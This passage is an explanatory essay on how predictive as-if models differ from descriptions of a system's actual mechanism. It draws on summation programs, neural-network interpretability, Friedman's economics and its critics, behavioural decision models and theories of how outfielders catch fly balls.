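# When a predictive model of AI behaviour reveals its actual mechanism

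## What is the difference between predicting a system and describing its mechanism?

A predictive model of a system takes a description of a situation and returns what the system will do in it. A description of the system's mechanism states which parts the system has, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour. A model can predict well without describing the mechanism. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives some standard examples. Ptolemy's astronomy located the planets in the night sky with an elaborate system of circles that does not explain why planets move, and a barometer forecasts sunny weather without causing it.

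Philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued over such cases for decades, and the argument now extends to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A network can therefore do a task well without anyone knowing how it does it.

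### Two programs for one sum

Two short computer programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. The first uses a loop, which starts with a total of zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n. The second computes n(n+1)/2, which gives the same sum because pairing 1 with n, 2 with n − 1, and so on makes each pair add up to n + 1. For n = 100, both programs return 5050.

Someone who sees only the inputs and the answers cannot tell which program is running. The two are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed. They can still differ on inputs the observer hasn't tried. If the observer has tried only positive whole numbers and now enters −3, the program with the loop returns 0 because the loop never starts, while the one with the formula returns 3.

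The two programs also differ in running time. The loop needs a hundred additions for n = 100 and a million for n = 1,000,000, whereas the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one division in either case. Their intermediate values differ as well. For n = 100, the loop has a total of 1275 after fifty rounds. The formula program computes 101, then 10,100, then 5050, and never holds 1275.

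The clearest evidence comes from intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an environment or an internal state to see what happens. If the loop is paused at any round, 7 is added to the running total and the loop then continues, the final answer is 5057. The formula program has no running total to change. Adding 7 to its first intermediate number, 101, gives a final answer of 5400, and adding 7 to its second, 10,100, gives 5053.5.

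Each program thus has its own mechanism. A mechanism is the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised, which together produce a behaviour. In the loop, the parts are a place that stores the total, a place that stores the counter, a step that adds the counter to the total, and a test that ends the repetition. This usage is close to a minimal definition by the philosopher Stuart Glennan, which Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) adopt in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. They stress that a mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon. The computer's fan, for example, is part of a mechanism for cooling, but not of the mechanism for adding.

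Suppose a sealed machine returns these sums, and an engineer uses n(n+1)/2 to predict its answers. If the engineer means only that the machine answers as if it multiplied n by n + 1, the formula is an as-if model, which predicts behaviour by supposing a process, whether or not that process occurs. If the engineer means that the machine really does multiply, the same formula is a process model, meant to describe the steps that produce the behaviour. The two models differ in what the engineer asserts, and therefore in what would prove the engineer wrong. If the machine took ten thousand times longer for a million than for a hundred, as it would if it added the numbers one by one, that would be evidence against the process model but not against the as-if model.

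An as-if model may be all its user needs, and the economist Milton Friedman defended such models by arguing that we should judge a theory by its predictions. Craver argues that a model of the mechanism is more useful because it lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, including when the familiar pattern would break down.

He illustrates the point with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli put a small trap in the floor of the tube, and three of seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, they kept following the same rule. The rule still got them the peanut, but if Povinelli's interpretation is right, it gave them no way to tell that the trap no longer mattered.

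### Rivals at one level, allies at another

Some accounts of a system seem to compete but answer different questions. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

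The two programs are the same at the computational level. Both compute the sum of the first n whole numbers, perhaps because a shopkeeper wants to know how many tins are in a triangular stack of n rows. They differ at the algorithmic level. At the implementation level, either could be run on a laptop or by a clerk with pencil and paper.

"The machine works out the size of triangular stacks" and "the machine adds one number after another" are therefore both true of the loop, so their supporters have nothing to disagree about. "It adds one number after another" and "it multiplies n by n + 1" agree on every total but conflict as accounts of the same run. Two engineers who both accept the loop may still disagree about which memory chip holds the total.

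The lower levels sometimes show in behaviour. On a computer whose whole numbers cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, a common limit, the formula program goes wrong from n = 46,341, because n(n+1) no longer fits, although the sum itself would. The loop stays correct up to n = 65,535. Where a program starts to fail is therefore evidence about its algorithm, which is one reason Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanism as opposites. The pattern of a system's errors can reveal much more about how it performs a task than its score alone.

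### How much must a model match?

The best-known answer in neuroscience comes from Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it meets the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) requirement. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

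Suppose the sealed machine runs the loop. A model with variables for the total and the counter passes, because each variable corresponds to something in the machine and the rule "increase the total by the counter" corresponds to something the machine does. The formula fails even if it gets every answer right, because nothing in the machine corresponds to the product n(n+1).

A predictive model can come to count as mechanistic without any change to its equations. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the electrical impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. It fitted the recordings and yielded many electrical properties of other neurons, yet Craver recounts that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves insisted it did not explain the impulse. Biologists later worked out the structure of the channels through which charged particles cross the membrane. According to *Explanatory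 models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), even philosophers who disagree about the original model accept that it is mechanistic once the relevant variables are taken to represent subunits of those channels.

Critics find the requirement too strict. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the explanation neuroscientists draw from one mathematical model does not fit the mechanist's scheme. Ross describes the model as minimal, meaning that it leaves out nearly all the detail of particular systems to show why systems with different details behave alike. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, also holds that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation.

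Even a model with no mapping can be instructive, because it can show what is possible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, such as for a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own type. Segregated blocks still formed. The model weakened the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it did not show how any actual city became segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually one.

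These objections establish that mapping is not the only route to an explanation. They give less support to the claim that a model can describe how a particular system works when its variables correspond to nothing in that system. The dispute there is over how detailed the correspondence must be. Cao and Yamins offer a looser version of the requirement, called 3M++, designed for cases where an artificial neural network serves as a model of the brain. Such a network has no cell chemistry or individual nerve impulses, so it appears to fail the requirement when that is read literally.

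Their version makes two demands. The model must be runnable: given new inputs of the kind that the real system receives, it must produce the behaviour in question. This sets a limit on how much detail the modeller may leave out. The model's parts must also map onto the brain's parts by the same kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's. No two monkeys have matching neurons one for one, at least in the higher visual areas. Researchers therefore often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in the corresponding area of another:

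response of neuron i in monkey T = a₁ × (response of neuron 1 in monkey S) + a₂ × (response of neuron 2 in monkey S) + …

with constants a₁, a₂ and so on that stay the same for every image. If that is the sense in which two monkeys have the same visual area, Cao and Yamins argue, one cannot fairly ask more of a model. They concede that the weighted sum is provisional and probably somewhat too permissive.

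Networks trained to name the objects in photographs predict the responses of neurons high in the monkey's visual system fairly well. Their late layers account for about half the variance in those responses. The figure rises to about 87 per cent after a correction, based on unpublished data, for how imperfectly one monkey's neural responses predict another's.

The looser standard still excludes models that match only inputs to outputs. One such model is a seven-layer network fitted to the inputs and outputs of a detailed biophysical simulation of a single brain cell. It predicted the simulation's outputs well on inputs held back from the fitting. But the cell does not contain seven subsystems in series, and the network's weights do not correspond to anything in it. Cao and Yamins class this network as a method of curve fitting.

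### What is inside a neural network

Cao and Yamins treat the network as the model and the brain as the target. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do, treat the network as the target. They can read and alter every number in it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the network is still hard to understand because it contains billions of numbers.

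A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with every input.

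A network's units may not count as parts of a mechanism, because a unit is a piece of arithmetic and not an object like a valve. Rabiza (2024) replies in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that units are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the physical hardware. The unit may also not be the right part to single out. Williams and colleagues see no privileged level at which a network divides into its true components, and would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

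A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most language models rely on attention. At each position in the text, the network calculates a weight for each earlier position and mixes in activations from those positions in proportion to their weights. In "Anna thanked Ben because he had", attention can carry information about "Ben" to the last position, where the network predicts the next word.

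The training distribution is the range of text a model is trained on and how often each sort of text occurs in it. It can affect behaviour that has little to do with predicting text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training task alone that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that McCoy's group asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The group's reasoning, which belongs to Marr's computational level, predicted this odd pattern of errors without any claim about how GPT-4 counts.

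Accounts of what a network does come in three main kinds:

- A behavioural model predicts the network's outputs from its inputs, sometimes by supposing that the network has goals or beliefs.
- A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property off the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections which, according to those who propose it, carries out a given behaviour.

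A behavioural model can predict a system's outputs without describing how the system produces them. Barez and colleagues note that two networks with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways, and that one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails as soon as conditions change.

Looking inside a system does not immediately show how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. For example, in many programming languages the loop program's counter is 101 when the loop ends, and 101 is also the first number that the formula program computes. An investigator who found 101 in memory might conclude that the machine uses the formula. But changing it to another number at that point would not affect the answer.

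Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish finding that a component matters from finding what it does. The distinction is relevant to circuits, which researchers often test by activation patching, replacing an activation from one input with the activation from another and observing the output. Adding 7 to the loop's running total changes the answer from 5050 to 5057, and so does adding 14 to the formula program's 10,100. Both results show that a stored number affects the answer, but not what role it plays in the calculation. Doubling is more informative because doubling the loop's total at the halfway point changes the answer to 6325, while doubling the product in the formula program changes the answer to 10,100.

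## Why did economists defend models that misdescribe how people decide?

In the 1940s economists argued in the *American Economic Review* over how firms decide what to produce. In textbook theory, a firm maximises its profit by expanding until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. Critics objected that businesspeople do not reason this way and that many price their goods at average cost. Milton Friedman thought the objection irrelevant. He treated the theory as an as-if model, which economists should judge by whether firms behave as it predicts.

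### The billiard player, the leaves and the firm

Friedman first made the argument in 1948, with the statistician Leonard Savage, about choices under risk. Expected utility theory supposes that a person assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much they value it. For each option, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. As Moscati (2023) recounts in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Friedman and Savage claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", not that they actually do the arithmetic. In their view, the theory's validity did not depend on whether psychologists could find any trace of the calculation.

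Their example was an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle accurately by eye, calculates instantly and hits the ball exactly as the calculation requires. Players don't do this, but the predictions are still reliable because someone who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

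In 1953 Friedman extended the argument to all of economics and added the example of leaves on a tree. Suppose each leaf is placed as if it sought as much sunlight as possible, given the position of its neighbours, and knew the physics needed to find the best spot. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, where something shades that side. Leaves cannot calculate or move, but they grow where the sun reaches them, and this passive process produces the same pattern as deliberate choice would.

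Friedman argued that firms are similar. A firm may act out of habit or by chance, but if its behaviour comes close to maximising its returns, it prospers and can expand. Otherwise it loses money and survives only with outside funding. The firms that remain will therefore tend to behave as if they were maximising returns.

Friedman made two claims here, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and ignore whether its assumptions are realistic. The second is that practice, growth or competition can make behaviour look calculated when nobody has calculated anything. For example, someone may agree that competition removes badly run firms but still want to know how the surviving firms make decisions.

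Friedman illustrated his claim about method mainly with the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² in time t, where g is a constant. The formula also works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, although the air there presses with about 15 pounds on every square inch. It fails for a feather dropped from the same roof, and for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air pressure is much lower. Measuring the pressure is therefore not enough to decide whether the air is "close enough" to a vacuum, and one has to compare the predicted time with the actual one. Friedman added that a statement of where the formula works is part of the hypothesis, so by his own standard an as-if model without such a statement is incomplete.

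### When does selection or practice produce optimal behaviour?

The economist Armen Alchian had published an argument based on selection among firms in 1950. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), he did not hold that firms act as if they maximised profits, and he agreed with a critic that the idea of maximising profit is suspect when managers cannot be certain of the results. But firms whose decisions turn out to be good do better, even if they decided at random, so an economist can predict what firms will be like later without attributing any aim to them.

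Suppose a hundred bakeries each pick a price for a loaf at random, somewhere between £1 and £5, and never change it. Only those charging between £2.80 and £3.20 cover their costs, and £3 is the most profitable price. After a few years only those bakeries are left, and an economist who assumes that bakers maximise their profits will predict the price of bread to within 20p.

Then flour gets more expensive and the best price rises to £4. Bakers who calculate would raise their prices within days. Bakers who don't calculate keep charging about £3 until they close, so the average price rises only as newcomers who happened to choose something near £4 replace them. Selection and calculation lead to the same price in a settled market, but to different prices for months or years after a shock like this.

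The example indicates that Friedman's claim about the world should hold only when people or firms face the same kind of decision many times, good and bad decisions have noticeably different results, and the environment stays the same long enough for the results to accumulate. Billiards meets these conditions because a player takes thousands of shots, sees at once where each ball goes, and plays with balls that behave the same way every day. By contrast, someone choosing a pension may do it once and learn thirty years later whether it was a mistake.

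Firms lie somewhere between the two. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, thought the theory of the maximising firm could perhaps be patched up for economies that are fairly stable and close to competitive equilibrium. But in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he said the theory had never dealt satisfactorily with uncertainty or imperfect competition.

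### What the critics replied

The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied to Friedman in 1963 that "unrealistic" has several meanings. An assumption may leave things out, as every description does. It may describe an idealised case, such as a vacuum. Or it may be plainly false of the things it is about. Friedman's examples make a good case for omission and idealisation, but a theory with plainly false assumptions will also have false consequences somewhere. Simon made a related point about the falling ball. When the vacuum formula gives a good approximation, air resistance has hardly any effect, so the formula is not wildly unrealistic in those conditions.

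Paul Samuelson, another leading economist, attacked Friedman's logic. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), part of a blog series, reconstructs Samuelson's argument. It treats a theory as a set of statements, and the theory's full consequences as everything that follows from them. The theory is one of its own consequences, so its assumptions and its full consequences are logically equivalent. Friedman asks only about some of the consequences, such as those concerning market prices. If these are true, they support only the part of the assumptions that is equivalent to them, just as correct totals from the sealed machine do not support the claim that it multiplies.

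Samuelson's standard is hard to apply because economic models predict only approximately, and it is unclear what logical equivalence requires of a model that is right to within a few per cent. The economist Stanley Wong objected in 1973 that Samuelson and Friedman both neglected explanation. A theory that is equivalent to a description of the facts doesn't explain why they occur, and neither does one that economists value only for its forecasts.

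Simon's own reply to Friedman was more practical. Friedman had suggested that nobody could test the assumption of rational behaviour directly, so economists could test only predictions about markets. Simon answered that this would be true if economists had no microscopes, but "we do have microscopes". Researchers can watch people decide, even second by second. Simon also doubted that the evidence from markets favoured maximisation. Economists often support utility maximisation by pointing out that people buy less of something when its price rises, which makes demand curves slope downwards. Simon quoted Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, who had shown in 1962 that this slope "largely results from the change in opportunities alone".

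For example, a household might spend £12 a week on apples and pears, which each cost £1 a kilo. If its utility is the kilos of apples multiplied by the kilos of pears, it maximises its utility by spending half its money on each, so it buys 6 kilos of apples. When the price of apples rises to £2 a kilo, it buys 3. A second household divides its £12 at random, with every division equally likely. It also spends £6 on apples on average, so its average purchase also falls from 6 kilos to 3.

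A thousand maximising households would have practically the same demand curve as a thousand of the other kind. But a single household's weekly shopping would show which kind it is, because a maximiser buys exactly 6 kilos every week and the other kind buys anything from none to 12.

Simon then described cases where the classical theory did worse than its rivals. The theory predicts a stable competitive equilibrium only if a firm's long-run costs rise again once it grows beyond a certain size. In many industries, however, costs at the largest scales are flat or still falling. Simon believed that no aggregate data required a theory of maximisation to explain them, though he conceded that showing this would take a much longer review.

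The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's position to judging a used car only by a test drive. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but looking under the bonnet can still help a buyer judge one. A buyer would have no need to look at the engine if they could first drive the car on every road it would ever travel. They can't do that, and an economist can't check all of a theory's predictions in advance either. People use theories mainly for situations whose outcome they don't yet know, and examining a theory's parts can help there.

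### A relation that breaks when policy changes

In 1976, Robert Lucas gave economists a concrete reason for the same worry. Economists then used large systems of equations, fitted to past data, both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. Lucas argued that forecasting success was no evidence that the equations could reliably compare policies. The equations summarise how people have been deciding, and those decisions depend partly on the policy people expect, so a new policy will change the equations.

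A small example uses inflation and unemployment. Each year employers and unions agree on a wage rise equal to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than wages, labour is cheap and firms take on more people. Suppose the true relation, in percentages, is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For twenty years the central bank aims at 2 per cent inflation, and unpredictable events push the actual figure to anywhere between 0 and 4. Everyone expects 2. A statistician who leaves expectations out of the analysis finds that

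unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

fits every year perfectly. With inflation at 0, 2 and 4 per cent, unemployment is 7, 6 and 5 per cent.

The government treats this equation as a list of options and decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent permanently, expecting unemployment of 4 per cent. In the first year unemployment does fall to 4 per cent, because wages have gone up by only 2 per cent. After that the negotiators expect 6 per cent inflation and agree wage rises of 6 per cent, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The equation now underpredicts unemployment by two percentage points every year. Its constant, 7, was 6 plus half of the 2 per cent inflation that people used to expect, so it depended on the old policy.

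Lucas thought this mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. The statistician's equation would have kept forecasting well if the central bank had not changed its policy. The two models predict the same observations under the old policy, but their predictions differ after an intervention, in this case the change of policy.

The critique gives less support to psychological realism than it may appear to. Lucas wanted economists to derive people's decision rules from the assumption that they optimise, given the policy in force, but people may only behave as if they optimise. To get the example right, a model needs to include whatever stays the same when policy changes, which here is the response to unexpected inflation. It needn't describe how negotiators think. But how long the fall in unemployment lasts depends on how quickly negotiators revise their expectations, so a model that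 assumes they expect the right inflation figure can't predict it.

### Is behavioural economics any more realistic?

From the late 1960s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments in which people systematically violated the assumptions of expected utility theory. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2011) reports that Tversky used to offer to design an experiment to refute any axiom about individual behaviour he was given. The paper also points out that Friedman's defence has become harder to sustain. He was defending false assumptions about individuals for the sake of accurate conclusions about markets, but economists now often want to explain individual behaviour itself.

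Behavioural economists built new models on findings like these. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it "identifies the actual causes of behavior". Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer rejected this test in 2008, in a defence of what they called mindless economics. They argued that economic models make no assumptions about the brain and draw no conclusions about it, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. Economists' evidence, in their view, is what people choose. This argument can defend a model used only to predict choices, but not one also used to explain why people choose as they do or to say whether a new policy will change how they choose.

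An attack also came from the psychologists' side. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) charged behavioural economists with doing what they criticised in others. They consider models such as prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's replacement for expected utility, almost surely wrong as descriptions of psychological processes. They argue that behavioural economists build these models by adding parameters to the old formula until it fits people's decisions.

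An extra parameter will nearly always improve a model's fit to data already collected, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the mind. A better test is whether the model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. Friedman wanted to judge the older theory, expected utility, by its predictions, but a review cited in Gigerenzer's *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) puts the power of expected utility models to predict new data "in the poor-to-nonexistent range". Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, find it far from obvious that behavioural models predict better than classical ones, and note that economists have not agreed on a single form of prospect theory.

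Economists must then have other reasons for keeping models that are false and predict poorly. In their earlier paper, Gilboa and colleagues suggest that many models serve as analogies. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, for instance, idealised buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, and under certain assumptions trade collapses completely. An economist can compare a real market with this imaginary one, as a doctor compares a patient with earlier cases. An economist who uses the model this way makes no general claim that an experiment could refute. Friedman had regarded a statement of where a model applies as part of the hypothesis, but a model used as an analogy comes without one, so its user has to judge where it applies.

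### One choice between lotteries, under three models

Gigerenzer's own programme looks for heuristics, simple rules that people can actually follow, such as the rule by which a fielder may reach a fly ball by watching the angle of gaze. For choices between lotteries, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006. They offered it as a process model. Moscati illustrates it with two lotteries:

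- Lottery A pays $120 with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.90.
- Lottery B pays $50 with probability 0.15 and $5 with probability 0.85.

Expected utility theory assigns a utility to each amount. Suppose the utility of x dollars is x to the power 0.88, so that each further dollar adds slightly less than the one before. Then the utility of $120 is 67.6, of $50 is 31.3, of $5 is 4.1, and of $0 is 0. Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 6.8 for A and 8.2 for B, so the theory predicts that the person will choose B.

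Prospect theory measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a version with the same power, 0.88, for gains, and with the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

for a probability p of gaining at least a given amount. This raises small probabilities. A chance of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.186, and one of 0.15 gets 0.227. In lottery B the person is sure to gain at least $5, which has a weight of 1, so the $5 outcome receives what the $50 outcome leaves over, 0.773. The totals are now 12.6 for A and 10.3 for B, and the predicted choice is A.

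The priority heuristic involves no such totals. A person first compares the worst outcomes, $0 and $5, and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the best outcome on offer. A tenth of $120 is $12, so the person goes on to compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, 0.90 and 0.85. These differ by less than the required 0.10, so the person compares the best outcomes, $120 and $50, and takes the lottery with the larger one.

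| Model | Lottery A | Lottery B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.10 × 67.6 = 6.8 | 0.15 × 31.3 + 0.85 × 4.1 = 8.2 | B |
| Prospect theory | 0.186 × 67.6 = 12.6 | 0.227 × 31.3 + 0.773 × 4.1 = 10.3 | A |
| Priority heuristic | best outcome $120 | best outcome $50 | A |

Choosing A is consistent with expected utility theory. If utility equals the number of dollars, the totals are 12 for A and 11.75 for B, and all three models predict A. A longer series of choices would narrow the possibilities, but prospect theory and the heuristic may still make the same prediction for many of them.

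Prospect theory and the heuristic differ much more in the information they require. Prospect theory, read as a process, requires a person to combine each outcome with its probability, so we would expect their eyes to move from $120 to 0.10 and from $50 to 0.15. The heuristic requires them to compare the lotteries, looking from $0 to $5 and then from 0.90 to 0.85. A person who follows it in this example never needs the probabilities of the best outcomes.

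Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen used this difference to test the heuristic in 2008. They showed people lotteries on a computer screen, with the amounts and probabilities hidden in boxes that opened when the mouse moved over them, and recorded which boxes people opened and in what order. The heuristic accounted for some of the variation in how much attention people paid to the outcomes. But people often moved between an outcome and its probability, which no step of the heuristic requires.

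This is strong evidence that the heuristic doesn't fully explain how those people decided, and their choices alone would not have provided it. It doesn't show that they multiplied anything, because someone might look from $120 to 0.10 just to note that a large prize is unlikely.

The heuristic's supporters have a possible answer. According to Brandstätter and his co-authors, people do not use the heuristic when one lottery has at least twice the expected value of the other, and a person checking for this would move from outcomes to their probabilities. But people would then have to calculate expected values before using a heuristic that is meant to spare them such calculations.

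### Can a fictional mechanism explain?

Moscati uses that last point in arguing that the heuristic is also an as-if model, like prospect theory and expected utility theory. Its steps are easier than those of prospect theory, but a person must still work out a tenth of the best outcome and compare differences with it, and introspection gives no sign that people do this. The heuristic also ignores all outcomes between the worst and the best, although there is experimental evidence that people consider them.

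The obvious defence is that people carry out the steps unconsciously. Moscati regards this as an indirect way of conceding the point, because the only support for an unconscious calculation would be that it fits people's choices, which as-if models already do. This argument goes too far, because records of what people look up and how long they take to decide are also evidence about a process, whether or not people are aware of it.

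Moscati also cites research showing that people find even simple multiplication hard. This is good evidence that they don't deliberately compute expected utilities, but weaker evidence about what their nervous systems do, since the billiard player may be just as bad at mental arithmetic.

Moscati doesn't think being as-if makes a model worse. Economists use as-if models to organise their thinking, to ask how choices would change if some hidden component were different, and to work out how to influence people. He thinks a fictional mechanism can serve these purposes as long as the theory built around it accounts for people's choices. He is willing to call the result a "story" if others want to reserve "explanation" for true accounts.

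The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List take the opposite view. They argue that people who accept a science's best theories should provisionally accept that the things those theories refer to exist. They would treat preferences and beliefs like any other unobservable entity that a successful theory requires. Moscati answers that decision theory has no single well-established theory that could settle which entities to accept. One version of expected utility theory would commit economists to the existence of preferences but not heuristics, and the priority heuristic would do the reverse.

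Uskali Mäki, another philosopher, defends a more modest realism. He argues that a model may describe an imaginary situation with false assumptions and still contain a mechanism that operates in real situations, as the vacuum formula isolates gravity from the air. Moscati objects that modellers would have to know the real mechanism before they could build a model around it. But Mäki allows scientists to suspend judgement on whether a theory is true for as long as they need. An economist can therefore propose a mechanism first and look for evidence of it later, as Johnson and his colleagues did for the priority heuristic. Moscati limits his own view to current decision theory and accepts that later theories may deserve a realist reading.

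## How does an outfielder reach the ball, and how were the rival theories separated?

A baseball outfielder stands far from the batter and has to reach the spot where a high ball will come down before the ball does. A physicist could calculate that spot, and a good fielder, like Friedman's billiard player, succeeds as if by doing the same calculation. Psychologists can study fielders more closely than economists can study firms, because they can change a ball's flight while someone is running towards it and record what the runner does a third of a second later. They have proposed several process models of catching, but most predict that a competent fielder will reach the same spot at about the same time, so successful catches alone do little to distinguish between them.

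### Three theories of the same run

The most obvious theory is trajectory prediction. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces it to Saxberg, who suggested in the 1980s that outfielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and use them to simulate its flight internally. The fielder then goes to the predicted place and waits. Supporters cite Willie Mays of the New York Giants, who turned his back on a long fly ball in the 1954 World Series, ran straight to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. Others doubt that anyone could predict a flight well enough. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) recounts Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton's argument that a fielder would have to allow for air resistance, wind and spin.

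In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could manage without a prediction. Take a ball that starts and lands at eye height and meets no air resistance. It travels horizontally at a constant speed v, gravity accelerates it downwards at g, and the flight lasts T seconds. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), which is zero at both ends of the flight. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). The elevation angle is the angle by which someone has to look up to see the ball, and its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance. For someone standing at the landing point,

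tan(elevation angle) = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v).

The remaining time, T − t, cancels out. From the landing point, therefore, the tangent rises at an even rate until the ball arrives.

Suppose the flight lasts 4 seconds at a horizontal speed of 20 m/s, so that the ball lands 80 m away. The tangent then depends on where a motionless fielder is standing:

| Time | At 80 m (landing point) | At 90 m | At 70 m |
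|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

For a fielder standing at 80 m, the tangent rises by about 0.25 every second. At 90 m it rises by 0.21, then 0.18, then 0.10. The rise slows because the ball will drop in front of the fielder, who should run in. At 70 m the rise speeds up, reaching 0.82 in the third second, and the fielder should run back.

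The same test works for a fielder who is already moving. One who starts at 90 m and runs in at a steady 2.5 m/s will meet the ball. The gap between them closes at 22.5 m/s, so the tangent is gt/45, which is 0.22, 0.44 and 0.65 after 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the rise is even again. Chapman proposed that fielders adjust their speed to keep the rise even. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation, because the fielder cancels any speeding up or slowing down in the rise. A fielder who does this doesn't need to know g, v or T, or where the ball will land.

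Air resistance makes real balls depart from Chapman's curve, but *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2001) notes that his central finding also holds for real flights. The paper often describes the strategy in terms of the angle itself, which keeps rising but more and more slowly. In the 80 m column, the angle is 14, then 26, then 36 degrees.

A popular version of the idea, often called the gaze heuristic, is a different and narrower rule. In Gigerenzer's wording, which Belousov and his co-authors quote, the fielder should "adjust your running speed so that the angle of gaze remains constant". Suppose the fielder at 80 m, who is already in the right place, starts following this rule after two seconds, when the tangent is 0.49. A second later the ball is 14.7 m high and 60 m out. To keep the angle constant, the fielder would have to be 30 m beyond the point beneath the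 ball, at 90 m. That means running back 10 m in one second and then coming in again, whereas a fielder who lets the angle rise can stand still. McLeod and his co-authors point out that a constant angle would in principle lead to a catch, since a fielder intercepts any ball whose elevation angle stays between 0 and 90 degrees throughout its flight. But a fielder with limited running speed can reach more balls by letting the angle increase.

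Chapman's rule concerns running in or back. When a ball goes to one side, fielders could follow many paths that keep the tangent rising evenly, and the rule doesn't determine which one they take. In 1995, Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a more complete theory, called linear optical trajectory. It adds a second angle, measured horizontally at the fielder, between the launch point and the point on the ground beneath the ball. According to the theory, fielders run so that the tangents of the two angles stay in constant proportion.

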